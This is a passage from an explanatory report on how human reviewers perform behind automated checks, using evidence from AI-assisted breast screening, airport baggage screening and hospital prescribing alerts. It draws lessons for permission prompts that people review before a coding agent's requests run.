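PRAIM is also weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" exams with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjusting for the radiologists and the AI's tag, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, which is 17.6% higher with AI, but more than half of that gain comes from the adjustment.

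### Did the "normal" tag make people less careful?

PRAIM's software also scored the control group's exams in the background. This allows a rough comparison of how people read images that the software had passed, with and without its help.

| Exams the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
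| Cancers per 10,000 exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The AI group found cancer in these exams a little more than half as often as the control group. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 15. The counts aren't adjusted, the women in the two groups may have differed, and some control readers had seen the tag before switching programs. The AI group also recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't fit the idea that readers cleared the exams without checking them carefully.

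Even if the tag caused the whole gap, the loss would be small compared with the gain from the alerts. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in its "normal" exams, 16 more than it did, while 204 diagnoses followed the alerts. So a machine can make people worse at checking what it passes and still improve the overall result.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the AI tagged "normal". The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, 1,905 recalls after a "normal" tag led to the detection of the 20 cancers, with about 94 false alarms for each cancer found.

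### Where the extra cancers came from

The gains may come partly from sorting making cancer less rare in high-risk exams. In MASAI, screening found cancer in 1 in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about 1 in 200 in the control group, and people tend to find more of what they see often. Lång and colleagues deliberately relied on this, expecting the scores to help radiologists miss fewer cancers in high-risk exams and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

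A reader study at high prevalence shows how strong such a shift could be. Three breast radiologists reread 758 old mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. The original readers, working at ordinary prevalence, had caught 61% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 6 of the 379 healthy women. Without AI, the three radiologists caught 81% and wrongly recalled 124. They were much readier to recall women, which doesn't mean they looked more carefully. Prevalence also may not explain the whole difference, because they were different people from the original readers and their false alarms had no consequences for patients.

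False alarms hardly changed in MASAI, so a general readiness to recall can't explain its result. But radiologists could have found more cancers with the same number of false alarms and no extra effort if the AI's score made them readier to recall women who scored 10 and more reluctant to recall the rest. They recalled 14% of women with a score of 10 and 1.2% of those with lower scores, compared with 2.0% of the control group. The researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's exams, so they couldn't compare decisions on similar images with and without a visible score.

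Radiologists may also have used the time they saved to look longer at suspicious exams. Lång and colleagues didn't measure reading time. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for exams with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds for exams with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. But suspicious images take longer to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group.

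In the eye-tracking study where AI drew radiologists' gaze to suspicious areas, the 12 radiologists did better with AI without taking longer over the 150 exams (Iversen, 2025, *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*). This is some evidence that better review doesn't require extra time. The AI seems to have directed the radiologists' effort rather than increased it.

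The best direct evidence is for the marks and alerts. PRAIM's 204 diagnoses after an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the adjusted gain in detection was 1.0 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the gain even if radiologists' first readings were no better than before. MASAI's marks also appeared after a first look and could have worked the same way, but the trial didn't vary them separately from the scores.

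*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which radiologists read exams without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent an exam to a consensus discussion even if the radiologists had passed it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The increase in MASAI was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or the way MASAI showed AI information to readers could explain its larger gain. The trials were separate and used different systems, so comparing them can't show which order is better.

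### When the second reader can see the first decision

In MASAI, the second radiologist could see what the first had decided, as is normal in that part of Sweden. In Germany, the two radiologists read the images independently. If second readers tend to follow the first, their readings add less protection than independent ones would.

This is hard to detect from agreement alone, because two competent readers will agree about most mammograms anyway. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues (2022) compared second readers who could see the first decision with second readers who could not. Their data covered 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, all from a trial in which every disagreement went to arbitration. The readers who couldn't see the first decision provide a baseline for how often two people agree on the evidence alone. Since this was a cohort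 study, other differences between the two groups could affect the comparison.

If a second reader goes along with a wrong decision, the two readers don't disagree, so the exam doesn't go to arbitration by someone else. The same could happen if a reader goes along with a wrong AI score, but MASAI didn't test this, because it had no group of AI-sorted exams whose readers didn't see the scores.

### Dividing the cases

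In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues argue that people and AI should mostly judge different cases. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards them but didn't improve average accuracy, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did.

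They explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Let $q$ be the radiologist's own probability that disease is present, $p$ the probability after seeing the AI's prediction, and $L$ the logarithm of how much likelier that prediction is if disease is present than if it is absent. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,L+d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An ideal reader has $b=d=1$ and includes in $L$ only the information the AI adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimated $b=0.26$ and $d=0.87$. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is 50% likely, and the AI provides new evidence that is nine times as likely if disease is present as if it is absent. An ideal reader would raise the probability to 90%, but a reader with the estimated weights would raise it to 64%.

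The radiologists also counted some evidence twice, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. On average, AI help improved their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that disease was absent, and worsened those estimates when the prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time and the harm from missed diagnoses. When missed diagnoses were given little weight, the AI decided almost every case. When they were given great weight, people took part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The calculation assumes that people would read these cases as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who receives only the cases the AI couldn't settle might expect them to be difficult.

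The screening studies support the part of this argument that leaves clear negatives to the machine. Radiologists' readings of those exams found 6 of the 244 cancers in the first part of MASAI and 20 of the 1,679 in PRAIM's AI group. For the most suspicious exams, the studies give a reason to doubt the argument, because radiologists with AI help found many more cancers than radiologists without it and still rejected many of the AI's false alarms.

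How the software presents its results may explain much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists every prediction, including the uncertain ones that did harm. PRAIM's software did not classify the uncertain exams, about 39% of the AI group's total, so radiologists judged those themselves. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar division of work. The main exception is the safety net, where a radiologist and then the software assessed the same exam.

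## Airport baggage screening and the effect of rare threats

In the breast-screening trials, the AI sorted most of the cancers into a small group of exams, so radiologists reading that group saw cancer far more often than usual. Airport screeners, by contrast, almost never see a bomb. Psychologists have used simulated baggage searches to measure how such rarity affects the share of threats people catch. Their results matter whenever an automated check comes before a human one, because the automated check changes the proportion of dangerous items among those the person sees.

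### How much rarity matters

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images somewhat like those on a baggage screener's monitor. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff, who report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with some changes.

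Fleck and Mitroff asked twenty young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 18 blurred photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. A tool appeared in 50% of one set of 200 images, 10% of another 200, and 2% of a set of 1,000. The ten volunteers who worked under ordinary conditions missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, respectively, even though the researchers had warned them that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically. Half of the volunteers worked through the sets in reverse order, which made no systematic difference, so tiredness doesn't explain the result.

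Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study by Wolfe and others in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set and stayed better on the fifth, although practice could explain some of the improvement. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

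The effect may be much larger for threats that appear less than 1% of the time. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, the common and rare items were different, and players had had little practice at recognising the rarest ones.

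### The threshold for saying yes

In signal detection theory, a person's catch rate depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a dangerous item from a harmless one, and their threshold, which is how suspicious an item has to look before they stop it.

Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of suspicion, which is a number. For harmless items the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for dangerous items the same curve centred on $d'$, the sensitivity. If a share $p$ of items is dangerous, a missed threat costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

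$$t=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F}{M}\right).$$

If $d'=3$, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and half of the items are dangerous, the best threshold is 1.5 and the reviewer misses 7% of threats. If only 1% are dangerous, the best threshold rises to about 3.0 and the reviewer misses 51%, even though their eyesight and effort are unchanged. Missing a larger share of threats when they are rare can therefore be sensible, because the higher threshold reduces the total number of mistakes.

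Raising the threshold because threats are rare stops being sensible when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the threshold should return to 1.5 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, it should return to 1.5 if a miss is 999 times as bad. Wrongly approving the deletion of live customer data could easily be 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless command, so a reviewer who sets the threshold by prevalence alone will be far too lenient with such requests.

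People also have to decide when to stop looking. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an abstract by Wolfe and Van Wert on an experiment in which target prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 simulated bags. As targets became rarer, people's threshold for answering "yes" rose and they answered "no" more quickly. Both changes reversed as targets became more common. Sensitivity and the time taken to answer "yes" did not vary with prevalence. When 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms and became much slower to call a bag clear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, adds that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

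Prevalence therefore seems to change the threshold and the quitting time, but not sensitivity. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that a few studies, including the one with trained screeners, found changes in sensitivity.

Fleck and Mitroff think many of the misses are slips of the hand. Their other ten volunteers, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools. Before the corrections, these volunteers had missed tools about as often as everyone else, but they had noticed the tool just after answering "no".

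A correction key can't help someone who never looked at the target. Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students searching larger displays. The students missed 32% of the rare targets, and in more than half of those misses, they never looked directly at the target. Holding an approved deletion for a few seconds, with a button to cancel it, might therefore let users reverse some hasty approvals, but not those they gave without reading the command.

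### How a machine changes prevalence

A machine check changes the odds of danger by an amount that depends only on its own error rates. If the odds that an item is dangerous are $O$ to begin with, and the machine flags a share $h$ of dangerous items and $f$ of harmless ones, then

$$O_{\text{flagged}}=O\cdot\frac{h}{f}\qquad O_{\text{passed}}=O\cdot\frac{1-h}{1-f}.$$

In the example of 10,000 agent requests, the machine caught 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 90, and a pass divides them by about 10. A typical airport explosives detector of around 2020 caught 86% of explosives but raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a bag holds explosives by only 4.3, and no alarm divides them by 5.7. If 1% of bags held explosives, about 4% of flagged bags and 0.2% of the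 rest would hold them. Escalation therefore makes threats much more common among the items a reviewer sees only if the machine raises few false alarms.

By this reasoning, people should miss a larger share of the threats they see behind a filter and a smaller share under escalation. A backstop doesn't change prevalence. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of threats at 1% prevalence, as in the 2005 experiment, and 50% at 0.1%, which is a guess. Suppose also that the machine misses 10 of every 100 dangerous requests. Then 5 of the 100 would run with a filter and 3 with a backstop.

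### When screeners can overrule the alarm

Explosives detectors for cabin bags draw a red frame on the X-ray image around anything that might be explosive. In most countries that use them, a bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to a second screener, who searches it by hand, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security. Some countries let the first screener study the framed area and dismiss the alarm, to reduce the number of harmless bags searched. For hold baggage, screeners look only at images the machine has flagged. The manufacturer Smiths Detection calls this "alarm-only viewing" and would like to bring it to passenger checkpoints.

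Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested what happens when screeners can dismiss alarms. They had 122 professional screeners examine simulated bags with one of three machines.

| Simulated machine | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
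| Typical detector | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical detector, used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, as they would if screeners could tell every true alarm from every false one. The screeners did act more often on true alarms than on false ones, but with the typical detector they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. These explosives lack the wires, battery and detonator that make a bomb recognisable, and they often look like harmless organic material. The screener and the machine together caught fewer of them than the machine would have caught alone.

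Hügli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms start to ignore true ones. When a machine raises many false alarms, threats are still fairly rare among the items it flags for review. They are even rarer at real checkpoints than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that explosives, nearly all of them simulated for testing, appear in 1–2% of images. At that rate, only 4–8% of the typical detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment.

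Screening seems to work better when screeners can't dismiss the machine's alarms. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found that screeners and machine together detected explosives better when every alarm automatically led to a further search than when screeners could dismiss alarms. This produced slightly more false alarms, at a level they considered workable. CASRA recommends that if fewer than half of the alarms are correct, screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag for further search.

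A second search also provides evidence that the image can't, because someone opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive. The first screener has only the picture that the machine has already analysed. A person who is sent a doubtful agent request and sees the same command text as the machine is more like the first screener.

### What screeners find when the machine is silent

A filter needs people who can find what the machine missed. Screeners were quite good at this when the threat was a complete bomb. In the 2020 experiment, screeners and the machine together caught 79–88% of bombs, even with the machine that flagged only 21% of them. If the screeners acted on every correct alarm, they must have found at least 73% of the bombs that machine missed.

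A later experiment by the same research group supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners each judged 534 bags with a detector that flagged 48 of 64 bombs. The three groups of screeners caught 90–93% of all bombs, so they found at least 60–72% of the 16 it did not flag.

Neither result shows that screeners are unharmed when the machine raises no alarm. The published comparisons don't test the same bombs both with no alarm and with no machine, so the screeners might have found even more on their own. Threats were also common in the 2025 experiment, appearing in 24% of bags, and Huegli and colleagues expect real screeners to do worse. People also have good reason to keep looking when a machine misses a quarter of bombs, or most of them, unlike the robot in the circuit-board study,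 whose marks were perfect for an hour.

The 2025 experiment mainly studied the effect of alarms in the wrong place. The detector looked only for explosives, but screeners also had to find guns and knives. Each of the three groups of screeners got 32 wrong alarms. In one group these fell on harmless bags, in another they fell on bags that held a gun or knife outside the alarm's red frame, and the third group got a mixture. The share of knives that screeners missed was about 8 percentage points higher when the wrong alarms fell on bags with weapons in them, though screeners spent no less time on these bags. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the frame drew attention away from the rest of the image, or that screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with it.

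An agent's request, too, can pose more than one danger. If an automated check flags a command because it contacts an unfamiliar server, the user may decide whether the server is safe and overlook that the command also deletes a folder. Nobody has tested this with permission prompts, but the possibility is a reason for escalation systems to have users review the whole action as well as the flagged part.

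### Threats that aren't there

Airports make threats seem more common to screeners through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues.

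The system also measures each screener's catch rate. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to take further training. Catch rates show who is paying attention, which approval rates and reading times for permission prompts can't do. Anthropic's tester study planted a dangerous command in the same way, but only once per person and only to measure whether they caught it.

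There is little evidence on whether the practice improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and others in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted it compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. The American scores are secret. The US government's audit office, GAO, found in *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) that airports' reporting was incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also hadn't done a nationwide analysis of the scores it did have.

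Laboratory results are more informative. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 displays. Planting 50 more Ts, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the original ones. In a later version with two possible targets, planting raised the catch rate from 69% to 74%. Planting targets worked even without feedback if the planted target appeared often enough, which suggests that the main benefit comes from making the target seem more common.

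However, the planted displays made up a sixth of the total and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Airports plant far fewer, and the experiments don't show whether planting 2–4% is enough.

Planting targets also seems to help people find only the kind of target that is planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os and all of the planted targets were Ts, they found more Ts but no more Os. In a similar experiment, eye-tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted more often. A programme that planted only disk-erasing commands might therefore teach developers to spot those commands but not a harmless-looking script that leaks data. The same finding weakens the argument for a backstop, because letting people see the dangers that the machine would have caught keeps them alert to those dangers but may not help them spot the different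 ones that it misses.

Screeners could also learn to recognise the fakes as fakes. If a projected gun has sharper edges than a real one, or a slightly wrong shadow, people can score well by spotting the editing. Planted agent requests would have the same weakness if they didn't fit the work in progress. Each one also takes time and interrupts people with a false alarm, so too many could encourage them to assume that any alarming request is a test.

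### Bursts of common threats

Planted items can also be shown in bursts. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was occasional bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers looked for guns and knives, and the bursts contained different guns and knives from the ones they had to find afterwards. So the benefit can carry over to new examples of a familiar kind of threat.

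The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Becker and colleagues compared a burst of 50 displays with 50 scattered planted targets and found that both improved detection about equally, without increasing false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in their simple letter search that a change in the threshold would have been hard to detect.

A burst takes only a few minutes before a shift, and people know that it is an exercise, so it doesn't interrupt live work with fake emergencies as scattered planted threats do. The trained screeners in the 2013 study kept their improvement for at least one more set of bags. However, scattered planted threats show when somebody's attention has slipped.

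Neither method necessarily beats a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. That is a demanding comparison, and planted cases could still help someone who works alone. Simply making people wait looks less promising. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make searches more thorough, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the image a person hadn't yet looked at.

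## Prescription alerts and the pharmacist's check

Medicine ordered in a hospital is checked several times before the patient takes it. A doctor or nurse practitioner enters the order on a computer. Software checks the order and may show a warning, a pharmacist reviews it, and a nurse checks it again at the bedside, sometimes with a second nurse. These checks matter because giving a patient medicine is often irreversible.

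### What each gate knows about the earlier ones

The software checks each new order against the patient's record for problems such as allergies, excessive doses and harmful drug interactions. The warning usually appears after the prescriber has entered the order, and the prescriber can cancel the order or override the warning. The software is therefore a backstop that the prescriber can dismiss, like the German "safety net" in breast screening. It also pre-screens orders for the pharmacist, who reviews them later.

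Pharmacists check each order against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*. US hospital inspectors expect them to do this before the patient gets the medicine, with few exceptions.

But pharmacists may not know what the software found. *Heed This Warning! Don't Miss Important Computer Alerts* (2011), a column from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes pharmacies where a technician types in the order and a pharmacist checks it afterwards. The pharmacist compares the original order, the label and the product, and may never see the warnings that the technician dismissed. ISMP suggests holding orders with serious warnings until a pharmacist releases them, printing the warnings on a label, or giving pharmacists a daily list of dismissed warnings.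 There is often still time to act on a daily list, because many drug interactions take several days to cause harm. Allergies and some wrong doses leave less time.

At six US Veterans Affairs medical centres, prescribers who overrode a "critical" drug interaction warning had to type a reason, which went to the pharmacist with the order. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covered 291,890 overrides from about a year. For critical warnings, 53% of the responses were blank, possibly because the system accepted a single space as an answer. Pharmacists who rated the responses found only 20% useful for deciding whether the order was safe.

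### When the software stays silent

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested how such software changes the prescriber's own checking. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. Students could look up any medicine in a reference guide built into the system.

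For three patients, the students knew they had no checking software. For another three, the software correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the last three, it missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one.

| Software | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct warning | 8% | 5% |
| No warning about the unsafe medicine, false warning about a safe one | 78% | 64% |

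The last row is the closest prescribing example to a machine wrongly approving a dangerous request. Students missed far more errors than they did without software, even though the researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference guide. The rarity of errors might explain the difference in the circuit-board experiment, but it can't here, because every patient's list contained one unsafe medicine, with or without software.

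The false warning might explain part of this result. A student who removed the safe medicine may have felt they had dealt with the problem, much as airport screeners missed more knives when the alarm pointed at another part of the bag. Lyell and colleagues always paired the missing warning with a false one, so they couldn't measure the effect of a missing warning alone.

The software checked each medicine after the student had entered it, so its verdict couldn't influence the student's first choice. Students may have checked less because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. They may also have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that a medicine was safe, since they could still go back and remove it. Only the first explanation would apply to a strict backstop, where students couldn't go back, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

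Even so, fairly weak software would have helped these students. If it warns about a share $h$ of unsafe medicines, and students behave as they did in the experiment, the share they miss is

$$0.083\,h+0.778\,(1-h).$$

Students would miss fewer errors with the software than the 49% they missed without it whenever $h$, the share of errors the software catches, is above about 0.41. With software that catches 90% of errors, they would miss about 15%. If they had stayed as alert as they were without software, they would have missed 12%. The loss of attention therefore adds about 3 missed errors per 100, while the software prevents more than 30. Experienced doctors, or students who had learned how accurate the software was, might behave differently.

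Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no detectable difference. The half-finished order stayed on the screen, which may have helped them resume it.

### Why prescribers override most warnings

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to an earlier review cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. More recent figures are near the top of that range. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings that the system classed as very severe (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*).

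Many of these overrides were probably correct. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and one combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of the warnings. The pharmacists knew that a doctor had already decided to go ahead, which could have made them more lenient. But *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* also found that only one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who correctly acted on only those would dismiss 91% of warnings. A high override rate, like a high approval rate for permission prompts, doesn't show that people have stopped reading.

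Pointless warnings can produce the same cry-wolf effect as in airport screeners. Clinicians and researchers call this alert fatigue. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, cites a hospital where monitors in 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day.

Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for alert fatigue. Too many uninformative alerts might overload clinicians, or clinicians might get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

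The results fit overload better. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It fell by 10% with each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. However, they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

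These comparisons are between different clinicians, so the additional reminders may not have caused the lower acceptance. Repeated reminders are also less likely to contain anything new, and a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder still has that reason when it is repeated. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings, so a further fall would have been hard to measure.

This kind of fatigue differs from the decline over a long coding session in Anthropic's tester study. Even if a coding agent shows its user only a few prompts per day, too many of them could be uninformative.

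### Sorting warnings by severity

One remedy is to interrupt people only for the most serious problems. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues compared two US academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions (*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, 2009). The first hospital displayed warnings differently according to severity, and the second displayed them all the same way. Across 71,350 warnings, prescribers complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

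For the most severe warnings, compliance was 100% at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. But the tiered hospital used hard stops, which blocked these orders, so the 100% shows only that the block worked. Moderately severe warnings are better evidence on attention because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers complied with 29% of these at the tiered hospital and about 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the results, suggests that prescribers at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer warnings interrupted them. The hospitals may also have differed in their patients, staff and training, so tiering might not account for the whole gap.

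Tiering resembles escalation in that the machine selects which orders need a person's full attention. A less severe warning can be passive, appearing on the screen without requiring a response. There is less evidence on passive warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that most tested interruptive alerts, which require a response. Almost all reported better prescribing. This is good evidence for having warnings, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the warnings didn't interrupt.

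Hospitals can also choose whether a warning appears before or after the prescriber composes the order. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said that they quickly closed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Yet the New York clinicians accepted a typical 19% of reminders, which usually appeared when they opened a chart, and almost none of the drug warnings. These rates don't show which timing works better, because the two kinds of alert also differ greatly in content. A clinician can follow a reminder to give a flu vaccine by adding a step, but has to abandon a decision they have just made to follow a drug warning.

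Hospitals can also build checks into the order itself. A prescriber may start from an order set, a prepared group of orders that already accounts for some of the patient's details. This prevents some mistakes without asking anyone to judge a warning.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Hard stops avoid ignored warnings by making the machine's block harder to override. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

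The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians to either the hard stop or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The hard stop displayed a message that the software could not process the order. A clinician prescribing the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy if the patient needed it urgently, or enter that it was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts. A clinician prescribing warfarin saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first, with no way to appeal if the patient needed both.

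The hard stop changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group, where software silently recorded orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, so even a block that people can't just click away may become less effective over time.

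The trial was meant to last seven months, but the ethics board ended it early after 4 of the 52 patients for whom the alert appeared had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin one and three days late. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

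The same board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to leave the comparison group without the hard stop, because the benefit seemed obvious. Strom and Schinnar say it remains unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, since nobody reviewed how many patients had bled after taking both drugs.

A filter has the same weakness when the blocked action may be necessary. In the worked example of 10,000 agent requests, the machine blocked 99 harmless ones. If most of those can wait until someone reviews them, the blocks do little harm. If one is urgent, the person responsible needs a quick way to reach somebody who can release it. Strom told HCPLive that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A block in a case like that is very unlikely to be wrong.

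### Letting software approve routine orders

Some hospitals let software send orders on without a pharmacist's review, a practice they call automatic verification. This counts as escalation if the software sends only the doubtful orders to a pharmacist.

*Medication Dispensing*, guidance last updated in August 2023 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, does not allow hospitals to verify selected medicines automatically as a general practice. It makes limited exceptions, for example when waiting for a pharmacist could harm the patient or when a practitioner stays in control of ordering, preparing and giving the medicine. The Joint Commission has since reorganised its medication standards.

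Emergency departments have widely used automatic verification. *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) found that 32,000 of more than 46,000 orders in one children's emergency department bypassed the pharmacist in a year. Until August 2024, the emergency department of a hospital in Portland, Oregon, sent only a short list of high-risk medicines to a pharmacist. It now sends everything except a few low-risk medicines that patients need quickly. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) describes a comparison of safety reports from before and after the change, but it has no results yet.

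In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues tested automatic verification at the Mayo Clinic without letting it affect patients. Experts wrote rules for ten common medicines, covering factors such as dose, allergies, laboratory results and duplicate orders. For five days in April 2022, the software applied these rules in the background while pharmacists reviewed the same orders without seeing its output. The researchers counted an order as rejected if the pharmacist refused or changed it, or if someone cancelled it while it awaited verification.

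| Software's verdict | Orders | Rejected at pharmacist review | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 7,493 | 105 | 1.4% |
| Flagged | 5,911 | 166 | 2.8% |
| All | 13,404 | 271 | 2.0% |

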